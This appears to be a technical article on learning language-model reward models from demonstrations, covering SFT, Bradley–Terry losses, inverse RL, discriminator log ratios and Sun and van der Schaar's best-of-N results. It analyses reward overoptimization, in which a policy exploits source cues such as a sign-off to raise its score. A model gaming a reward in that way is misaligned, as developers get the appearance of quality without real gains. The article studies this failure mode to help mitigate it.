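# Reward models for language models learned from demonstrations instead of preference labels

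## Demonstrations, preference labels and reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to express how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate responses. They usually fit the reward model to preference labels, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. A smaller line of research instead uses demonstrations, which are responses that a person or a stronger model has written as examples of the behaviour the developers want. Researchers fit the reward model by contrasting these demonstrations with responses from the language model being trained.

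### The standard pipeline

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses a student's question to illustrate the usual way of training an assistant. The student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A good response advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and explain it, and includes a short letter that apologises and names a new deadline. A bad response tells the student to say they were busy, on the grounds that professors have to deal with it.

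Training begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. For a prompt $x$, the model gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Researchers also call a language model a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

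A base model only continues text, so developers first show it demonstrations. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), minimizes the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights, $D_{\mathrm{demo}}$ the collection of prompts with their demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that collection. The loss falls as the demonstrations become more probable. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, training amounts to predicting each token of the polite letter from the tokens before it. The loss has no term for how bad any other response is, so a slightly clumsy letter and a rude one both count only as responses that differ from the demonstration.

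Preference comparisons supply the grading that demonstrations lack. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for later work. About 40 contractors provided demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked four to nine model responses for each prompt in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

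To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula follows from a simple picture of the annotator, who perceives each reward with some random error (drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever response then looks better. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the preference reward model means choosing its weights $\phi$ to minimize

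$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\mathrm{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $D_{\mathrm{pref}}$ the collection of comparisons. If the model scores the polite letter 2 points above the rude one, this pair adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging; if it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the pair adds 2.13. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team put it at the average score of the human demonstrations, an early case of demonstrations serving as a yardstick for a reward.

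In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of well-scored responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

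The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The second is a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

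It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy puts its weight on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. For a given reward the best policy has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two letters that the reference model finds equally likely, one of them 2 points better. With $\beta=1$ the optimal policy writes the better letter about 7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta=0.5$ about 55 times as often. The formula also works backwards. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, so a trained policy carries an implicit reward that anyone can compute from two probabilities, without a separate reward model.

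Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this three-stage recipe canonical but describes how practice has moved well beyond it. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs. It then adds reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts where the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Leading models now go through many such rounds. A verifier can check a sum or run a unit test, but it can't judge whether a letter to a professor strikes the right tone, so learned rewards are still useful for tasks like that.

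### Best-of-N selection and overoptimization

A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Researchers like this as a test of reward models because it avoids the complications of reinforcement learning. It also stays close to the original model, with a divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000.

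Either way of using the score can go too far, because a reward model only approximates human judgement and hard optimization exploits its errors. If polite letters won most of the comparisons, the highest score might go to a letter that apologises in every sentence. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could check "real" quality at every point.

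More comparisons improve the policy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore raises the largest useful value of $K$ by only a fixed amount. Their law concerns preference comparisons between responses from one model and does not necessarily apply to a reward learned from demonstrations.

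### Pairs without an annotator

Demonstrations and comparisons both carry information about what people want, yet the standard pipeline extracts a reward from only one of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, ask why. The obvious answer is that a comparison has a winner and a loser, while a demonstration stands alone. Their reply is that the policy can supply the loser. Give it the student's prompt, let it write its own letter, and take the demonstration to be the better of the two. The pair then goes into the same kind of loss as before:

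$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{demo}},\;y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the policy's response. The result is a demonstration reward model.

A close variant drops the pairing and trains a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(x,y)$ estimates the probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration rather than a model output. Demonstrations are its positive samples and model responses are its negative samples. The reward is the logarithm of $D$ or of the odds $D/(1-D)$. For an ideal classifier, both depend only on how much more likely the demonstrator is than the model to produce the response.

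This approach assumes that the demonstration is better than the policy's own response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as the expert data are of high quality. The assumption is safest at the start of training, when the policy is weak. As the policy improves, more of its responses will match or beat the demonstration, but the loss will still treat them as worse, because the label depends only on where the text came from and not on a human annotator's judgment, which could change.

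Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already uses the same demonstrations, so learning a reward model from them needs a justification. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that SFT teaches a model to reproduce expert outputs but doesn't produce an explicit objective that anyone could inspect, use to choose among responses, or optimize further. A reward model can score responses that no demonstrator wrote.

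The two methods also differ in how far they push the policy. In a toy case from Li and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third response. SFT, taken to its optimum, moves all the probability to that response. Suppose instead that rewards must lie between 0 and $R$ and that the policy must be optimal under the KL-regularized objective. The third response then gets $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 0.79 when $R/\beta=2$, and the other two keep about 0.11 each. Keeping that probability helps if the reference model's estimates for the other two responses contain useful information, but hurts if those responses are rude letters. The example shows only that the methods differ, and the outcome depends on the bound and on $\beta$.

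### Origins in inverse reinforcement learning

Learning a reward from demonstrations is an older idea than language models. It is called inverse reinforcement learning because it looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. The alternative was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can land in a situation the expert never met, where it makes a larger one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning applied to text, so a model that begins a letter with an odd sentence has to continue a letter unlike any in the demonstrations. How much this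 matters for language is unsettled. Zeng, Viano and colleagues cite recent theory in which cloning does not deteriorate over long sequences, provided that training minimizes the loss exactly, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

Older algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon instead trained two networks against each other, an idea borrowed from the generative adversarial networks that produce images. Training alternates between two steps: a discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the policy is updated to make its actions look more like the expert's. (In their notation $D$ is high for the learner's actions and $\log D$ is a cost; the convention above is the reverse.) They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the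 hardest, a walking humanoid, cloning never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every amount of data they tested. On a simpler reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations.

Ho and Ermon's method needed few demonstrations but a great deal of trial and error in the simulator. Trial and error is easier with text, because the environment only appends the chosen token and new attempts need only computation. It is harder to get a lasting reward model from the method, because Ho and Ermon wanted a good policy and treated the learned cost function as a means to it. If the policy imitates the demonstrations perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every response, and a constant score cannot rank responses. Someone who wants to keep the reward model therefore has to decide when to fit it and against which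 responses. A frozen reward stays unchanged while the policy trains, while a refitted reward, as in Ho and Ermon's method, is retrained on the policy's newest outputs.

Several groups have since applied these methods to language models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) learn a reward and a policy from demonstrations alone, arguing that human preferences are implicit in them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys the field.

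### Expected gains and the main worry

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) makes the fullest case for demonstrations over preference labels. Preference learning works best when annotators keep judging the policy's newest outputs, which is expensive. Demonstrations do not require this repeated annotation, but they save only the expense of comparisons. Someone still has to write them, and one demonstration usually costs more than one comparison.

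Proponents of demonstrations also expect them to be less noisy than preference labels. Annotators often have to choose between two similar responses from the same model, and they don't always agree. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But a careless demonstrator produces bad examples just as a careless annotator produces bad labels, so Sun and van der Schaar's claim that demonstration data are always of higher quality is too strong. They themselves warn that demonstrations can pass on the biases of their source.

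The remaining advantage of using demonstrations is privacy. A hospital may have thousands of records in which doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions can serve as demonstrations, but be unable to show any of them to outside annotators or a commercial model. It could fit a demonstration reward model on its own machines. This works only where the demonstrations already exist in-house. In their experiments, Sun and van der Schaar got demonstrations from GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which would have sent any private prompts to OpenAI.

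Despite these gains, Sun and van der Schaar raise one main worry: the reward model may learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of how good it is. The two responses in an ordinary comparison typically come from the same language model, so authorship doesn't help predict which one is preferred. A demonstration and a model response always have different authors, and any feature that distinguishes them can lower the training loss. Suppose the demonstrators close every letter with "Kind regards" and the policy usually writes "Best wishes". The reward model can then achieve a low loss from the sign-off alone. A feature like this, which reveals the author but has no bearing on quality, is a source cue. Sun and van der Schaar mention verb usage and response format as likely cases. A policy trained against such a reward will learn to write "Kind regards", and its score will rise whether or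 not the student gets better advice.

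## What a classifier between demonstrations and model outputs measures

If the classifier is flexible enough and has unlimited data, the score of a response is log(p/q), where p is the probability that the demonstrator writes it and q is the probability that the model does. A sign-off such as "Kind regards" therefore raises the score if the demonstrator is more likely to use it than the model is. Quality affects the score only to the extent that the demonstrator and the model differ in it.

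### The optimal discriminator

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrator answers it with $y$, and $p_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x)$ the same for whichever language model supplies the negative samples. With equal numbers of positive and negative samples, training the discriminator means minimizing

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{model}}}\big[\log(1-D(x,y))\big].$$

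Each average is a sum over possible responses. A response with $a=p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)$ and $b=p_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x)$ contributes $-a\log D-b\log(1-D)$, and an unrestricted discriminator can choose its output for every response separately. The derivative of this contribution, $-a/D+b/(1-D)$, is zero at $D=a/(a+b)$, so

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)+p_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x)}.$$

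Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this in the paper that introduced adversarial training. The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equal $a/b$, and their logarithm, the logit, is

$$\log\frac{D^*(x,y)}{1-D^*(x,y)}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The logit is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, for a response that the demonstrator writes four times as often as the model does, and 0 for one that both write equally often. Sun and van der Schaar use the logit as their reward for language models. The network already computes it as the input to its final sigmoid. Unequal class sizes shift every logit by a constant. With two model responses per demonstration, for example, every logit is lower by $\log 2$, and the ranking stays the same. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) includes a correction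 for this shift.

### The pairwise loss has the same optimum

The Bradley–Terry loss with the demonstration always as the winner looks like a different method, but it measures the same ratio. Take two possible responses $u$ and $v$ to one prompt. Training presents $u$ as the demonstration and $v$ as the model's response with a probability proportional to $A=p_{\mathrm{demo}}(u\mid x)\,p_{\mathrm{model}}(v\mid x)$. The opposite order has $B=p_{\mathrm{demo}}(v\mid x)\,p_{\mathrm{model}}(u\mid x)$. If $\delta=r(x,u)-r(x,v)$, the two orders together contribute $-A\log\sigma(\delta)-B\log\sigma(-\delta)$ to the loss. This has the same form as the discriminator's loss, so the minimum is at $\sigma(\delta)=A/(A+B)$, or $\delta=\log(A/B)$. Written out,

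$$r(x,u)-r(x,v)=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(u\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{model}}(u\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(v\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{model}}(v\mid x)}.$$

The reward that satisfies this for every pair is the log ratio plus any function $c(x)$ of the prompt. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) derives the same optimum as a step toward a method that trains the policy directly.

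Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved a more general version that allows any number of negative samples for each positive one. They also found that the binary classifier has to get the level of its scores right for every prompt, while the ranking loss only needs the differences between scores for the same prompt. A small reward model therefore has an easier task with pairs. More negatives per demonstration also help, because under either loss the estimates approach the precision of maximum likelihood as the number of negatives grows, and generating extra model responses requires only computation.

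The free term $c(x)$ rarely matters in practice. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also removes it by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. But the term does matter if a developer filters a data set with one threshold for all prompts, because $c(x)$ can differ between prompts.

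### Why preference labels behave differently

When an annotator labels the pairs, $\delta$ does not depend on who wrote each text. Suppose some procedure selects the pair $u,v$ with probability $q(u,v)$ and the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward $r^*$. Then $A=q(u,v)\,\sigma(r^*(u)-r^*(v))$ and $B=q(u,v)\,\sigma(r^*(v)-r^*(u))$. The factor $q$ cancels in $A/B$, so $\delta=r^*(u)-r^*(v)$.

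Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved this in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* for every $q$ that gives each pair positive probability. As an illustration, they drew 32,768 pairs of numbers uniformly between −10 and 10 and labelled them according to an artificial preference distribution with two peaks. A small network trained on the labels recovered both peaks, although the distribution of the pairs had none. With language models, it therefore makes no difference in the limit whether one model wrote both responses or two models wrote one each. For example, if annotators don't care how a letter ends, ending it with "Kind regards" doesn't change the reward, even when one of the models always does so.

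The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and annotators may not follow the formula. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that a group of annotators with diverse viewpoints can lead to a badly fitted model. With demonstration pairs, the probabilities of both writers stay in the result instead of cancelling.

### The assumption that makes the ratio a reward

To read the log ratio as a measure of quality, one has to assume something about how the demonstrator writes. The usual choice is

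$$p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

This has the form of the optimal policy under KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The demonstrator writes as the reference model would after ideal training on the true reward $r$, and $\beta$ expresses how strongly that reward shapes the writing. Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, after the formula in physics that gives the probability of a state from its energy. Taking logarithms,

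$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

so a classifier with negative samples from the reference model recovers $r/\beta$ up to a constant per prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same identity, in the form of the trained policy's implicit reward, to learn from preference pairs. Nobody knows the demonstrator's $\beta$, but it only sets the scale, which developers adjust anyway when they choose their own KL penalty.

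An older version of the assumption leaves out the reference model. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes an expert whose behaviour becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. The reward is then $\log p_{\mathrm{demo}}$, which inverse reinforcement learning can fit by maximum likelihood. This reward suits text less well because the log-probability of a letter is a sum over its tokens and drops with almost every word, so short letters would be favoured regardless of content. Dividing $p_{\mathrm{demo}}$ by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ largely removes this effect.

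The equation itself assumes little, because setting $r=\beta\log(p_{\mathrm{demo}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes it true for any demonstrator, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the demonstrator writes. The stronger assumption is that this $r$ is what people care about. Human demonstrators did not learn to write by improving on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the formula treats every habit of theirs that the reference model lacks as a goal. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot controllers with the same logit, describes the reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success".

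Resemblance can still be a useful target. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, trained a discriminator to separate real images from an image generator's samples, then used its logit as the reward in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. For one generator, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Scores from human-preference reward models also improved, though the training never used them. The discriminator received only features from a pretrained image network, because one given the raw output might rely on irrelevant artifacts. Looking like a real photograph is also most of what people want from a generated image, whereas a letter can look exactly like a demonstration and still give the student bad advice.

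### A sign-off worth more than good advice

Real data sets often have only one demonstration per prompt, which is far too little to estimate the probability of any particular letter. The network therefore has to rely on features that recur across prompts, and a sign-off recurs much more reliably than good advice. Suppose that 80% of demonstrations give good advice and 95% end with "Kind regards", while the model gives good advice 50% of the time and writes "Kind regards" 5% of the time. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each source and that nothing else distinguishes the sources. The ratio is then a product of one factor for each feature, and its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms.

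| Letter | Share of demonstrations | Share of model outputs | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, "Kind regards" | 76% | 2.5% | 0.97 | +3.4 |
| Bad advice, "Kind regards" | 19% | 2.5% | 0.88 | +2.0 |
| Good advice, other sign-off | 4% | 47.5% | 0.08 | −2.5 |
| Bad advice, other sign-off | 1% | 47.5% | 0.02 | −3.9 |

Good advice adds $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ and bad advice adds $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$, a gap of 1.39. The right sign-off adds $\log 19=2.94$ and the wrong one subtracts the same amount, a gap of 5.89. A letter with bad advice and the right sign-off therefore scores 4.5 points higher than a letter with good advice and the wrong one. These are the scores of the perfect classifier, so the result is not a failure of training.

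The classifier's accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a program that checks only the last line. Once the classifier has learned the sign-off, learning about the advice as well lowers its average loss only from 0.199 to 0.189, so training would give a real network little push to learn about the advice. High accuracy at separating sources is weak evidence that a reward model can rank one model's responses. Wiliński and colleagues also distinguish between these two abilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) that verbosity can also be a source cue.

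The damage depends on how developers use the score. In best-of-N selection, a letter with "Kind regards" wins whenever the sample contains one. The chance that the winner gives bad advice is $0.975^N-0.95^N+0.475^N$. It falls from 50% for a single letter to 13% for $N=5$, then climbs to 23% for $N=16$ and about 25% for $N=27$. It then falls again, because a large sample is likely to include a letter with both the sign-off and good advice. If developers selected by advice alone, the chance would be below 0.01% by $N=16$.

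In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn both the sign-off and the good advice, so one doesn't have to displace the other. If the classifier's logit is used as a frozen reward, with the original model as the reference and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is the demonstrator, which gives good advice 80% of the time. But 93% of its KL divergence from the original model comes from the sign-off. If training stops early or the KL penalty is high, most of the change in the policy is in the sign-off.

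The choice between $\log D$ and the logit also matters here. Both rank responses identically, so the choice doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it does affect training. Among letters that already end with "Kind regards", good advice adds 1.39 to the logit but only 0.09 to $\log D$. A policy trained on a frozen $\log D$ would learn the sign-off and then gain almost no reward from improving its advice.

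### Choosing the negative samples

If the negative samples come from some policy $q$ other than the reference model, the optimal score gains a term:

$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The last term lowers the score of whatever $q$ writes more often than the reference model. Under the Boltzmann assumption this is an error, but it can be useful. The best negative samples share the demonstrator's habits but are lower in quality, because the shared habits then cancel out of the score. Suppose $q$ has learned to write "Kind regards" 95% of the time, as the demonstrator does, but still gives good advice only half the time. The score is then +0.47 for good advice and −0.92 for bad, whatever the sign-off. If $q$ had instead learned to give equally good advice but kept its own sign-off, the score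 would measure only the sign-off.

This is also the argument for refitting the discriminator during training. Wiliński and colleagues point out that a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the policy's current responses from the demonstrations. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, hope for a kind of curriculum, in which the policy matches superficial features first and the discriminator then has to rely on deeper ones. In the example, this would happen if the policy learned to add the sign-off before it improved its advice.

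### When the policy catches up with the demonstrator

However, if developers refit the discriminator at every stage, its signal fades as the policy, which already matches the demonstrations' sign-off, improves its advice.

| Policy's share of good advice | Score of good advice | Score of bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 65% | +0.21 | −0.56 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
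| 90% | −0.12 | +0.69 | −0.81 |

At 80% the policy matches the demonstrator, so the discriminator outputs one half for every input and every score is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the adversarial game ends at this point, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Finn and colleagues proposed a remedy that works when the policy's probabilities are known, as they are for a language model. They build them into the discriminator:

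$$D(x,y)=\frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{e^{f(x,y)}+\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Only $f$ is learned. The optimum is $e^{f}=p_{\mathrm{demo}}$ for any policy $\pi$, so $f$ remains informative even when $D$ is one half everywhere, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also derives. Subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from $f$ recovers $r/\beta$ up to a constant per prompt. But $f$ is hard to estimate because it has to learn the log-probability of an entire response. In simulated control tasks, Fu and colleagues found that learning from whole trajectories worked very poorly because the estimates varied too much, so they scored single actions instead. A simpler way to keep a reusable reward is to save the discriminator fitted against the reference model, but both approaches also keep the reward for "Kind regards".

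In the last row of the table, the policy has become better than the demonstrator. Good advice is now more typical of the policy than of the demonstrations, so the refitted reward scores bad advice higher and pushes the policy back towards 80%. Individual pairs where the model's answer is better do much less harm. At the start, the model's letter has the better advice in 10% of pairs, the demonstration has it in 40%, and the rest are ties. The loss treats the demonstration as the winner in every pair, but good advice still scores higher, by $\log(40/10)=1.39$. The mislabelled pairs shrink this gap and reverse it only if they outnumber the correctly labelled ones.

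A frozen reward does not reverse in this way. If developers keep the original discriminator's logit and lower $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, the optimal policy gives good advice in 94% of its letters, more often than the demonstrator did, and writes "Kind regards" in 99.99% of them.

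## Sun and van der Schaar: which texts to use as positives and negatives

Developers who want to keep "Kind regards" out of the reward can change which texts the classifier compares. Sun and van der Schaar (posted May 2024, revised January 2025) ran the first direct test of that choice for language models. They kept the demonstrations and the language model fixed and varied only where the positive and negative samples came from.

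### Three pairings

After SFT, a developer has three sets of responses to the same prompts: the demonstrations, the initial model's responses, and the SFT model's responses. Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator on each pair of sets and named each reward model after its two sources. Init–Demo uses demonstrations as positives and the initial model's responses as negatives, which is the arrangement described so far. SFT–Demo keeps the same positives but uses the SFT model's responses as negatives. Init–SFT, the version they recommend, uses the SFT model's responses as positives and the initial model's as negatives, so the demonstrations matter only because the SFT model learned from them.

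Their reason is that a demonstrator such as GPT-4 and a small model being trained are different kinds of model, so their texts give the discriminator many cues about which model produced them. The SFT model is a fine-tuned copy of the initial model, so the texts from those two should be more alike. They expected SFT–Demo to do worst, because fine-tuning has already narrowed the gap in quality while the texts still come from different kinds of model. They also point out that the reward model has to rank the SFT model's own responses, which are in its training data under Init–SFT but not under Init–Demo.

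### Which source cues disappear

This reasoning has a gap, because SFT copies the demonstrator's style along with everything else. If every demonstration ends with "Kind regards", the SFT model will soon write it too, and the sign-off will separate its letters from the initial model's just as well as it separated the demonstrations. The log ratios from the previous section show what does change. For ideal classifiers,

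$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

so the Init–Demo score is the sum of the Init–SFT score and the SFT–Demo score. Choosing Init–SFT means dropping the last term, which holds everything about the demonstrator that fine-tuning failed to copy.

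Suppose the letters also contain a second source cue, an elegant turn of phrase that the demonstrator uses in 90% of letters and the small model can't learn. Suppose too that SFT teaches the sign-off completely and the good advice halfway. The last three columns give the difference in score between a letter with the feature and one without it.

| Feature | Initial model | SFT model | Demonstrations | Init–Demo | Init–SFT | SFT–Demo |
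|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 50% | 65% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| "Kind regards" | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0 |
| Turn of phrase | 10% | 10% | 90% | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 |

Init–SFT removes the turn of phrase from the reward but leaves the sign-off at full strength. It also loses more than half of the signal about advice, because the reward can't capture good qualities that the SFT model didn't learn.

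Init–SFT can still work much better for best-of-N selection. The candidates come from the SFT model, and 95% of them already end with "Kind regards", so the sign-off rarely decides between two letters. With five candidates, the letter that Init–SFT ranks highest gives bad advice 0.8% of the time. The letter that Init–Demo ranks highest does so about 13% of the time, and 16% with 16 candidates, because Init–Demo ranks a letter with the turn of phrase above one with good advice. The harmful cues are therefore the ones that still vary among the candidates. A habit that fine-tuning has taught only halfway would do more damage than one it has taught completely, which hardly varies.

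The developer has both models in the Init–SFT ratio, so can compute the score without training a classifier. The score is the SFT model's implicit reward relative to the initial model. Sun and van der Schaar show that maximizing its average amounts to moving away from the initial model and towards the SFT model. A policy that continues in that direction can surpass the demonstrator. In the example, training from the SFT model with $\beta=0.5$ would raise the share of good advice to 86%, compared with the demonstrator's 80%. It would also amplify any other changes SFT made, including any bad habits.

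### Results with best-of-N selection

Sun and van der Schaar took their prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with human preference labels, which has one part on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing the conversations. OpenAI's content filter blocked many of the harmful prompts, leaving 25,600 demonstrations for 42,500 harmlessness prompts, compared with 42,700 for 43,800 helpfulness prompts. The policy was GPT-2, from 2019, for harmlessness and Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from 2024, for helpfulness. For comparison, they fitted a reward model to the human preference labels.

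A publicly available reward model for each task served as the judge. Responses could be no longer than the average demonstration, 48 tokens for harmlessness and 128 for helpfulness, which limited how much a reward model could gain by favouring long answers. On harmlessness, the judge gave these average scores to the selected responses:

| Reward used for selection | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
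| Init–SFT, trained classifier | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Init–SFT, computed from the two models | 1.93 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| Preference reward model | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Init–Demo | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| SFT–Demo | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |

The SFT model scored 1.79 without any selection, and the demonstrations scored 1.70. Init–SFT therefore improved on both, and outperformed the preference reward model at every N. The version computed directly from the two models did slightly better still, but requires two or three language models in memory.

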